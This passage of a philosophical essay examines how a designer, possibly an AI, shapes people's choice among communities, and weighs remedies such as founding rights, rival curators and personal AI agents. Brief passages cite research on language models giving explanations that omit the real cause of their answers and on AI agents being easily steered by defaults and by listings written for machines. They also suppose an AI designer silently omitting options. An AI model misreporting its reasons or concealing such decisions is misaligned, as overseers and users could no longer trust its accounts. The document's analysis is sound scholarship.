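A lottery still needs a list of options to draw from. Suppose the menu has ten communities. Five are farming villages that differ only slightly, and the other five are a city, a monastery, a fishing port, an artists' colony and a mining town. Each village has 400 residents, the city has 20,000, and the other four have 2,000 each. The designer has to place 1,200 people who have expressed no preference.

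| How the draw works | The five villages together | The other communities |
|---|---|---|
| Every community has an equal chance | 600 people (50%) | 120 each |
| Every type has an equal chance | 200 people (about 17%) | 200 each |
| Chances match current population | 80 people (about 7%) | 800 to the city, 80 to each of the others |

All three draws are random, but the share of people who start in a farming village ranges from 7 to 50 per cent across them. The designer can't use chance to choose which draw to hold without first deciding how to count the possible draws.

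Each method also gives communities a reason to present themselves differently. If every community has an equal chance, a village can split in two on paper and raise the farming share to six in eleven, or about 55 per cent. If every type has an equal chance, a village gains by claiming to be unique. As one of five farming villages it gets 40 newcomers, but if it persuades the designer that its views on baptism make it a seventh type, it gets about 171. If chances match population, the city grows each year because it is already large.

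Philosophers of probability know this problem from the principle of indifference, which holds that possibilities should get equal probability if there is no reason to favour any of them. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), John Maynard Keynes showed that the resulting probabilities can depend on how one divides the possibilities. Someone who knows nothing about a book's colour might give even odds that it is red, but by the same reasoning she would give even odds to black and to blue, which is impossible because the three probabilities would add up to more than one.

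The same difficulty affects any menu that treats communities equally. If five of the ten listings are farming villages, a random order puts one of them at the top half the time, and equal space for each listing gives farming half the pages. Patten's standard requires treating rival ways of life alike, but it doesn't specify whether the five villages count as five ways of life or one.

### The neutral capital

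Instead of drawing lots, the designer might send undecided people to a place nobody minds. In the Archipelago, that place is the capital, which UniGov governs and Alexander describes as "an inoffensive, neutral option".

*Why I think Archipelago is the worst post on Slate Star Codex*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks sensible questions about this government: who its members are, what checks there are on them, who controls the army, who teaches the compulsory class for children, and who decides the curriculum. Alexander says that people are happy to pay UniGov's taxes, and the critic replies that they seem to have no say in how it governs. Readers learn little about the capital except that its borders are open.

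People who commented on the post thought this was unfair. One compared it to criticising a model of the atom for explaining electrical wiring badly, since Alexander wanted to clarify a choice between more and less separation, not to draft a constitution. That's a good defence of his essay, but someone who actually had to build the capital would still need to answer all the questions.

A city can't avoid having an official language or languages, school hours, public holidays and rules about alcohol. Closing its shops on Sunday suits Christians, but people who don't keep a day of rest are better served if the shops never close. What people call inoffensive is usually inoffensive to people like themselves. Most readers of Alexander's blog would probably feel at home in a tolerant, secular city with good restaurants, but a girl from Aldermoor who has eaten with four hundred people every night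 of her life might find a rented room there stranger than a monastery.

Alexander had a stricter idea of neutrality earlier in the same essay. He wrote that liberalism works only if everybody can see that the common principle doesn't let one philosophy judge the others, so it can't come from the Bible or from *Atlas Shrugged*. Letting people leave may satisfy that condition, but putting one city first on every child's list doesn't, at least if the other communities are never listed first.

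UniGov also has a stake in how it writes the list, though this doesn't mean it would cheat. Alexander suggests that someone who grows up in a community with high taxes and good schools, then leaves for one with low taxes, might have to pay extra tax to UniGov. UniGov would then earn money from some of the people who move, while also teaching children about moving. Anyone the other communities reject will end up in the capital, under UniGov's direct rule.

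The capital would be easier to defend if UniGov claimed less for it. A city that admits anyone at any hour, without asking what they believe, is useful even if it isn't neutral, and somebody should probably run one. A list could describe it in those terms and assign its position at random.

### Standards that don't mention welfare

A planner can also avoid judging what is good for people by judging the menu on something other than welfare. Mitchell proposed that if a planner can't avoid influencing people, a libertarian should want the planner to protect those people's liberty. The planner should first try to weaken the influence, for example by asking people for their reasons. If some influence remains, the planner should choose the arrangement that leaves people freest, even if another would make them better off.

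Under this standard, the designer could not start anyone in Aldermoor, however happy they might be there, because they would have to hand over their savings. The designer would prefer somewhere with short leases, ordinary wages and a railway station, which makes Alexander's capital a good candidate after all. The standard would also rule out the Guardian's reason for leaving W off the menu, since the Guardian trades liberty for welfare. It would favour printing in Aldermoor's description both that seven in ten of its children stay and that three in ten leave.

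But someone still has to judge which arrangement leaves people freest. A quiet town may be easy to leave but have only two kinds of work, while a city with a hundred kinds of work ties people down with mortgages. People also find it hardest to leave a place where they have made friends, so a designer that cared only about keeping people free to leave might start them among neighbours they didn't much like. Mitchell could reply that friends don't take away anyone's liberty, but then his standard doesn't address the attachment that made Stonebridge so hard to leave.

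The economist Robert Sugden developed another alternative in *The Opportunity Criterion* (2004) and *The Community of Advantage* (2018). Suppose a customer takes cake when cake is at the front and fruit when fruit is at the front. Sunstein and Thaler would try to work out which she really wants. Sugden denies that either choice must have been a mistake, or that she has hidden, consistent preferences for an expert to discover. He thinks it is in people's interest to have more opportunities, whatever they choose. Among several people, this means that any group should be able to make any feasible arrangement among themselves that they would all accept. Sugden addresses his advice to people deciding how to live together, and he thinks economists too readily imagine that they are advising a benevolent ruler.

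By Sugden's criterion, W belongs on the menu if enough people would be willing to run it and live in it on terms they all accept, even if the designer is sure they will regret it. Aldermoor belongs there too, provided its members accept the rule about savings. Ten copies of X could also be included if people wanted to live in them, so nobody has to decide how many types there are. The Critic and the Guardian would have no grounds for leaving anything out. The Constable might still have grounds, because the islanders' diseases could spread to people in nearby ports who never agreed to that risk.

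This is the more attractive criterion for deciding which communities should exist, mainly because it takes the question away from the designer. It is less useful for judging the designer's other powers. Carolyn's customers have the same opportunities whether the cake is at the front or the back, so the criterion doesn't determine where she should put it, or where the designer should start Ana. Someone must also decide what is feasible and who owns what before the bargaining begins. A hundred people who own land can found a fishing village much more easily than a hundred who don't. And it isn't obvious that Ana has an opportunity to live in W if nobody has told her it exists. If being allowed to go there is enough, the designer can satisfy the criterion while hiding W in a catalogue of ten thousand entries. If she has to know about it, someone must decide how much to tell her, which brings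 back the problem of descriptions.

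## Ways to limit the designer's control

The most direct way to apply Sugden's criterion is to let people found communities the designer hasn't offered, and to help them afford it.

### Land, money and companions

A founding right limits what Ana can lose from an omission to the cost of founding the missing community, so it helps her little while that cost is high. The framework could lower the cost by setting land aside, paying part of the bill and helping founders find one another. In the earlier example, W costs 250 to set up and each founder gains 3 by moving there, so it takes at least 84 founders to bring each share below 3. If the framework pays 100, 51 founders are enough, and the sixty people who want the fishing island can found it.

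People who want to form a new community may still wait for one another to move first. To avoid this, they can each promise to move once enough others have promised too. The Free State Project, which the political scientist Jason Sorens started in 2001, asked libertarians to promise to move to one small American state, later New Hampshire, once 20,000 people had signed. The project reached that number in 2016 and gave signers five years to move, but only about 6,000 had moved by 2022. Signing was free, and a deposit would probably make such promises more reliable, although it would shut out people with no savings.

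Somebody must also be able to refuse an application. Two groups may want the same bay, and their neighbours can reasonably object to a community that plans to empty its sewage into it. If the designer decides, it regains the power that the founding right was meant to take away. A court or separate board would be better, with a short list of grounds for refusal and a deadline after which the founders may go ahead. But even a short list can be interpreted too broadly. Ramsahoye wants to contain expansionist cultures, and thinks it would be necessary to exclude or even eliminate them if nothing else could stop their ideas from spreading. Interpreted loosely, "expansionist" could cover most missionary religions.

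Founders also need to know their permission will last. Ramsahoye considers charter cities, which are new towns with many of their own laws, the closest thing to a founding right today. One of them, Próspera, was founded on the Honduran island of Roatán under a 2013 law. The Honduran congress repealed the law in 2022, the supreme court ruled such zones unconstitutional in 2024, and the company behind Próspera has claimed nearly $11 billion in compensation. Many Hondurans had objected from the start that the zones gave away national territory. Unclaimed land is scarce, so giving some people a generous founding right usually means taking something from others.

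Even a well-funded founding right leaves descriptions and starting places to the designer, and it can't help Ana if she has never imagined W.

### Publishing the reasons

The designer could keep its powers but be required to publish a reason for each omission and default, and anyone could challenge those reasons before an independent body. The Guardian can't explain why it left out W without mentioning W, so Ana would learn that such an island is possible, and the omission would become more like a warning.

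The designer could publish the rule it uses to select communities, as Boston did for schools, and give reasons whenever it drops a community or refuses a request to list one. It can't explain every absence, because there is no limit to the communities it might have listed.

Knowing about an influence doesn't necessarily weaken it. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015), George Loewenstein, Cindy Bryce and colleagues had people fill in a hypothetical form about their end-of-life medical care. The defaults affected people's answers even when the researchers disclosed them. Publicity probably helps more by exposing the designer's reasons to critics who have time to check them.

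Personalised menus make those critics' work harder. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, points out that people can argue about a warning label because they have all seen it. If an AI steers each person differently, the only thing they all see may be a notice that it "may contain nudges in the public interest", which he thinks would be as pointless as the cookie banners on European websites.

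The published reasons may also be wrong. The Guardian could give the Grocer's reason, that too few people would go. An AI might even give a false reason without intending to mislead. Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, showed two older AI models worked examples in which the right answer was always A. The models then leaned towards A on new questions, but their explanations hardly ever mentioned the pattern. A reviewer would therefore have to check the designer's behaviour as well as its stated reasons, for instance by submitting invented applicants who differ in one respect and comparing their menus.

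### Putting it to a vote

In *The Power to Nudge* (2017), the philosopher Andreas Schmidt argues that nudging needn't put people under someone else's will if it is transparent enough and citizens control it democratically, and that real institutions can achieve both. This addresses the complaint about domination, because voters could remove a benevolent designer that began to misuse its power. Schmidt adds that companies already nudge people in ways that nobody controls, so democratic nudging can leave people less subject to others' power than they would be without it. Ana, for example, would still have to deal with Aldermoor's recruiters if the designer stopped steering anybody.

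Francesco Guala and Luigi Mittone (2015) suggest in *A Political Justification of Nudging* that voters have a good reason to get involved when they may have to pay for other people's choices. They doubt that planners can usually identify people's true preferences, so they don't justify nudging by people's own good. Someone who never saves for old age may leave others to support her, which gives them a legitimate interest in her decision. Similarly, if the framework has to house people who leave Aldermoor without their savings, its taxpayers can fairly insist that Aldermoor's description mention the savings rule. The Constable could use this argument, but it gives voters no grounds for protecting Ana from a hard life on a cold island.

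Voting is a poor way to decide which communities exist. The sixty people who want W will almost never win a majority, and Nozick's scheme was supposed to make one unnecessary. The designer can also change the electorate. If it has sent newcomers to Aldermoor for twenty years, those people and their children will vote on whether Aldermoor should continue. It would be safer to let voters set common rules for descriptions and defaults but not abolish communities they dislike.

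### Rival curators

If several curators, whether AIs or people, published menus, Ana could ignore one that left out W. Competition should also improve descriptions, since one curator can point out what another has omitted. It would help less with starting places, because someone who hasn't chosen a community probably hasn't chosen a curator either.

But then someone has to decide who may be a curator and in what order people see them. In 2010, after pressure from the European Commission, Microsoft began showing European users of Windows a screen on which they could choose a web browser. From May 2011 the screen failed to appear for about 15 million people, and Microsoft did not fix this for more than a year. People might also lose the chance to choose a curator without noticing. Sweden's pension market began with open entry for funds, but scandals over funds such as Allra led the government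 to tighten the rules, and since 2022 a state agency has acted as curator, selecting the funds that savers can choose from.

A licensing body would have much less power than a single designer if it could refuse curators only for dishonesty and had to list them in random order. A more serious problem may be that the curators turn out to be alike.

### How far a few options go

There is some evidence that curators built on different AI models might all neglect the same kinds of community. In *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026) gave 1,649 Americans ten dilemmas, each between two of five values (safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity). In one dilemma, a user with few savings and no new job has had a bad day and wants the AI to write a resignation letter. The AI can write it or first take the user through the risks. The researchers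 then put the same dilemmas to AI models from six families and analysed the 23 that answered most consistently. About 37 per cent of the people put helpfulness or autonomy first, but none of the 23 models did.

The trilemma in the title is about small menus. Suppose 100 people value three possible villages as follows, and there is room for only two.

| | Sociable village | Quiet village | Devout village |
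|---|---|---|---|
| 50 people | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| 40 people | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| 10 people | 2 | 2 | 9 |

If the designer offers the sociable and quiet villages, ninety people lose nothing and the other ten lose 7 each, a total of 70. If it offers the sociable and devout villages, the total rises to 80, but nobody loses more than 2, because the loss is spread evenly over forty people. With the quiet and devout villages, fifty people lose 2 each, a total of 100. So no pair gives all three groups the same loss when everyone lives in whichever of the two villages suits them better. The designer could even out the average losses by sending some people to a village they like less, but that would help nobody. Otherwise it must accept unequal losses or make room for the third village.

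Mitic and colleagues found the same conflict when they compared 23 real models with imaginary ones, each devoted to a single value. They measured how far people fell short of their ideal. With the real models, the average shortfall was 0.140. The three imaginary models that did best on average reduced it to 0.032, but raised the shortfall from 0.175 to 0.215 for people who put equity first. A different three kept every group's shortfall to 0.093 or less, but their average was higher, at 0.045. A long menu can also serve people worse than a short one with more variety. Two imaginary models, one devoted to honesty and the other to autonomy, gave a lower average shortfall than all 23 real ones.

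The study's exact figures shouldn't be applied to communities, because it was about AI models' values and used an American online sample. Its main measure also assumes that a person who cares slightly more about honesty than anything else would be happiest with a model that cares about nothing else. This assumption fits communities poorly, since few people who like quiet want to live in a hermitage. When the researchers assumed instead that people want a mix of values like their own, the best small menu consisted of mixed options. The arithmetic in the village example doesn't depend on any of this, however. Rival curators will help the ten devout people only if at least one curator caters to a group that small.

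### An agent of her own

Ana might do better with an AI agent that worked only for her. It could search for communities that aren't on the menu, check descriptions against other sources and arrange for her to leave a starting place she never chose. This would weaken all three of the designer's powers, but the agent could only find communities that already exist.

But the agent has to read the same lists as Ana, and current agents are easy to steer. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) sent 3,600 agents built on six recent models to a simulated online grocery shop. Without a nudge, the agents picked a given product about half the time. They kept it 92 per cent of the time when the shop had preselected it, and chose it 96 per cent of the time when the shop indicated that other customers preferred it. Reasoning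 at length first lowered the first figure to 86 per cent but raised the second to 98. Both nudges affected the agents more than they had affected people in the experiment that the study adapted.

Results vary between models. In the same study, longer reasoning reduced how often Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the default from 84 to 48 per cent, which is no more than chance. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models and 30 people on the same pairs of products. Persuasive labels such as "best seller" shifted people's choices by 9.9 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 4's by 37.2, but only eight of the 17 models moved more than people did. The most extreme results came from other cues, such as order. GPT-4.1 Nano favoured whichever product it saw first by 89 points, compared with 4 for people. With an agent like that, the order of the designer's list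 would matter far more than if Ana read it herself.

*LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) reports an earlier experiment using a game in which players choose between baskets of hidden prizes and pay to look inside. People ended up with the default basket 88 per cent of the time. Two models were close to that figure, but several others ended up with the default almost always. When the game recommended a basket at the outset, people took the suggestion 37 per cent of the time and the models between 62 and 99 per cent. Neither telling the models to reason step by step nor showing them how people had played solved the problem.

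Ana could warn her agent. When Cherep, Ma and colleagues told agents that the user didn't trust experts' recommendations, labels that cited experts lost nearly all their effect. But the agents treated any stated preference as the only one that mattered. If Ana said she liked quiet, such an agent might find her the quietest community in the catalogue and overlook the savings rule.

Communities may also learn to write for agents. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, studied more than six million product listings on Etsy, a marketplace for independent sellers. After the release of ChatGPT, the wording of new listings better predicted whether an AI would select the product, while a test with people found little or no change. The study can't show whether sellers did this on purpose or copied listings that sold well. Either way, Aldermoor's description could come to influence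 Ana's agent through phrases that mean little to Ana.

All these experiments involve small purchases or games, and agents may improve. But even an agent that is hard to steer would be a doubtful protection if the designer supplied it.

### General rules

In *Free to Optimize* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, preferred an AI that improves the background rules and then lets people make their own plans. This would be almost like improving the laws of nature. A powerful AI that kept steering each person towards a good outcome would instead leave people with little say in how their lives went. Yudkowsky drew on the legal practice of following precedent, which makes the law predictable enough for people to plan around.

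A designer limited in this way could rule that communities must return half of a leaver's savings, or that newcomers start in the nearest place with a spare room. It couldn't write a menu just for Ana, or send her to Stonebridge just because it thought she would like it there. This limit would sacrifice some benefits, such as the better matches between refugees and jobs that Bansak and colleagues estimated.

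General rules also limit an AI less if it can foresee their effects. If it knows that Ana will arrive near Stonebridge, the rule about the nearest spare room sends her there as surely as an order would. Ivanković and Moles would say that such a designer controls the result whether or not it meant to. But a general rule applies to thousands of other people, so tailoring it to Ana would move many of them too, and everyone can read it. Restricting the designer to general rules therefore protects individuals from special treatment better than it protects a population from gradual steering.

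### An AI that asks questions

Koralus wants AI to help people think a question through, as Socrates did, instead of arranging their options. He warns that people who refuse help from AI may be overwhelmed by the number of decisions they face, while people who accept it may end up with "autocomplete for life". He also denies that somebody has to design every choice. Many old cities, for example, have layouts that nobody planned.

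An AI of this kind might ask Ana what she would miss most about X, or why she has never considered living by the sea. Such questions would mainly weaken the designer's power over descriptions, because she would rely less on the designer's account and more on her own questions. The AI's questions might also lead her to imagine W.

Koralus's deeper argument is that societies learn when many people try things separately and respond to what happens, which is how science and markets improve. If everyone's decisions pass through an AI with one model of the world, people have fewer chances to find out where the model is wrong. He gives the example of workers whose employers promised them a fixed pension. They had no need to plan, which probably left them less prepared when the system changed. A designer that always found people a suitable community might likewise leave them helpless if it began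 to do the job badly.

The proposal's weakness is that questions can steer people too. "Who will look after you when you're old?" makes Aldermoor sound attractive, while "Could you live by someone else's timetable?" makes it sound unattractive, and the AI chooses which to ask. People who need a bed tonight won't want a Socratic dialogue, and Koralus accepts that nobody has time to examine every default. He also offers no trial showing that people choose better, or more independently, after such a conversation.

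### The body that nobody can leave

Each of these remedies needs someone to enforce it, and so does the exit right. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* points out that ordinary cooperation can sometimes sustain itself because everyone gains from it, whereas exit rights lack this built-in support.

The enforcer also has to decide what counts as a community. A company town might qualify, but it is less clear that a criminal gang or one family on an island should. Groups that the enforcer doesn't recognise get no land and can't take in people who want to leave other communities. So if the designer no longer sets the menu, part of the power to decide which communities exist passes to the enforcer, which people can't escape.

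A defender can reply that a thin framework differs from a curated menu in degree, and that the degree matters. A framework that forbids violence, lets people leave and allows appeals rules out few communities, and does so under published rules that people can challenge. A curated menu rules out nearly all of them, and the person who receives it seldom knows what is missing. Every legal system gives some body the final say, but some systems interfere in people's lives far more than others.

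The reply is good as long as the framework stays thin. But the thinnest framework helps people like Dina least, and one that helped her more would have to judge how communities raise their children, as Kukathas feared. According to the survey, people already dispute the line between preventing domination and imposing values in religious education, family practices and how communities punish their members, and the line will probably be no easier to draw when the enforcer is far more capable than the communities it oversees.

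### Three hundred people who want to lock the gate

Suppose 300 adults apply to found a community called Holdfast. They think people commit fully to one another only when nobody can walk out. Each promises never to leave, and they ask the framework to bring back anyone who breaks the promise. They all understand what they are signing.

Philosophers who care about liberty have disagreed about such cases. Mill wrote in *On Liberty* that the principle of freedom "cannot require that he should be free not to be free". Nozick thought that a free system would allow a person to sell himself into slavery. Applying Mill's view would mean overruling 300 adults about their own lives, while applying Nozick's would mean forcing members to stay in Holdfast even if they later wanted to leave.

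The framework could refuse to enforce the promise without banning it. The members could live by it and shun anyone who left, but they couldn't lock the gate, and nobody would bring a runaway back. A nun who has taken permanent vows is in roughly this position in most countries today. The refusal needn't be paternalistic on Shiffrin's account, since one can decline to help imprison people without thinking they judge their own good poorly. Keeping the gate unlocked is harder to justify this way, because it interferes with what the members agreed among themselves. The best argument for it is probably that it protects a woman who wants to leave now from a promise she made years ago.

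The founders would still lose the community they wanted, one that nobody could leave. No such community can exist under this framework, so the framework isn't neutral between ways of life. Many people would let heavy drinkers have themselves locked in for ninety days. If ninety days is acceptable and a lifetime isn't, someone has to pick a limit in between. Children born in Holdfast are an easier case, because they never promised to stay.

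Ramsahoye would go further and allow targeted, non-violent action to dismantle regimes that use the principle of non-interference to trap their members. But he also recognises that the same controls can both protect a small culture from outside influence and trap its members. An enforcer would often have to judge whether a closed border was meant to protect or to trap.

So the defender's reply mostly holds. Holdfast's founders know what the framework doesn't allow them to do and why, and they can argue for a limit of five years. When the Guardian left W off the menu, Ana didn't know there had been a decision. That difference would shrink if one AI both enforced the framework and wrote the menu, because it could exclude Holdfast openly and still leave out W without telling anyone. Only Holdfast's founders would know to appeal.

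The table shows how far each remedy limits the designer's three powers, assuming that somebody independent of the designer enforces it.

| Remedy | Which communities exist | How they are described | Where people start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding right with land and money | Strong limit for people with enough companions | No limit | No limit |
| Published reasons | Some limit on known communities, little on those nobody has thought of | Some limit, weaker if each person gets a different account | Some limit, though defaults still work on people who know about them |
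| Democratic control | Weak protection for minorities | Good for setting common rules | Good for setting common rules |
| Rival curators | Strong limit if the curators really differ | Strong limit if people compare them | Weak, since someone must choose a default curator |
| Personal AI agent | Finds unlisted communities but can't create them | Some limit, but current agents are easily swayed | Some limit, if it can arrange a move |
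| General rules only | Prevents personal menus | Prevents personal wording | Prevents personal placement |
| AI that asks questions | Slight, by helping people imagine alternatives | Fairly strong, if its questions are fair | Slight, by prompting people to reconsider |
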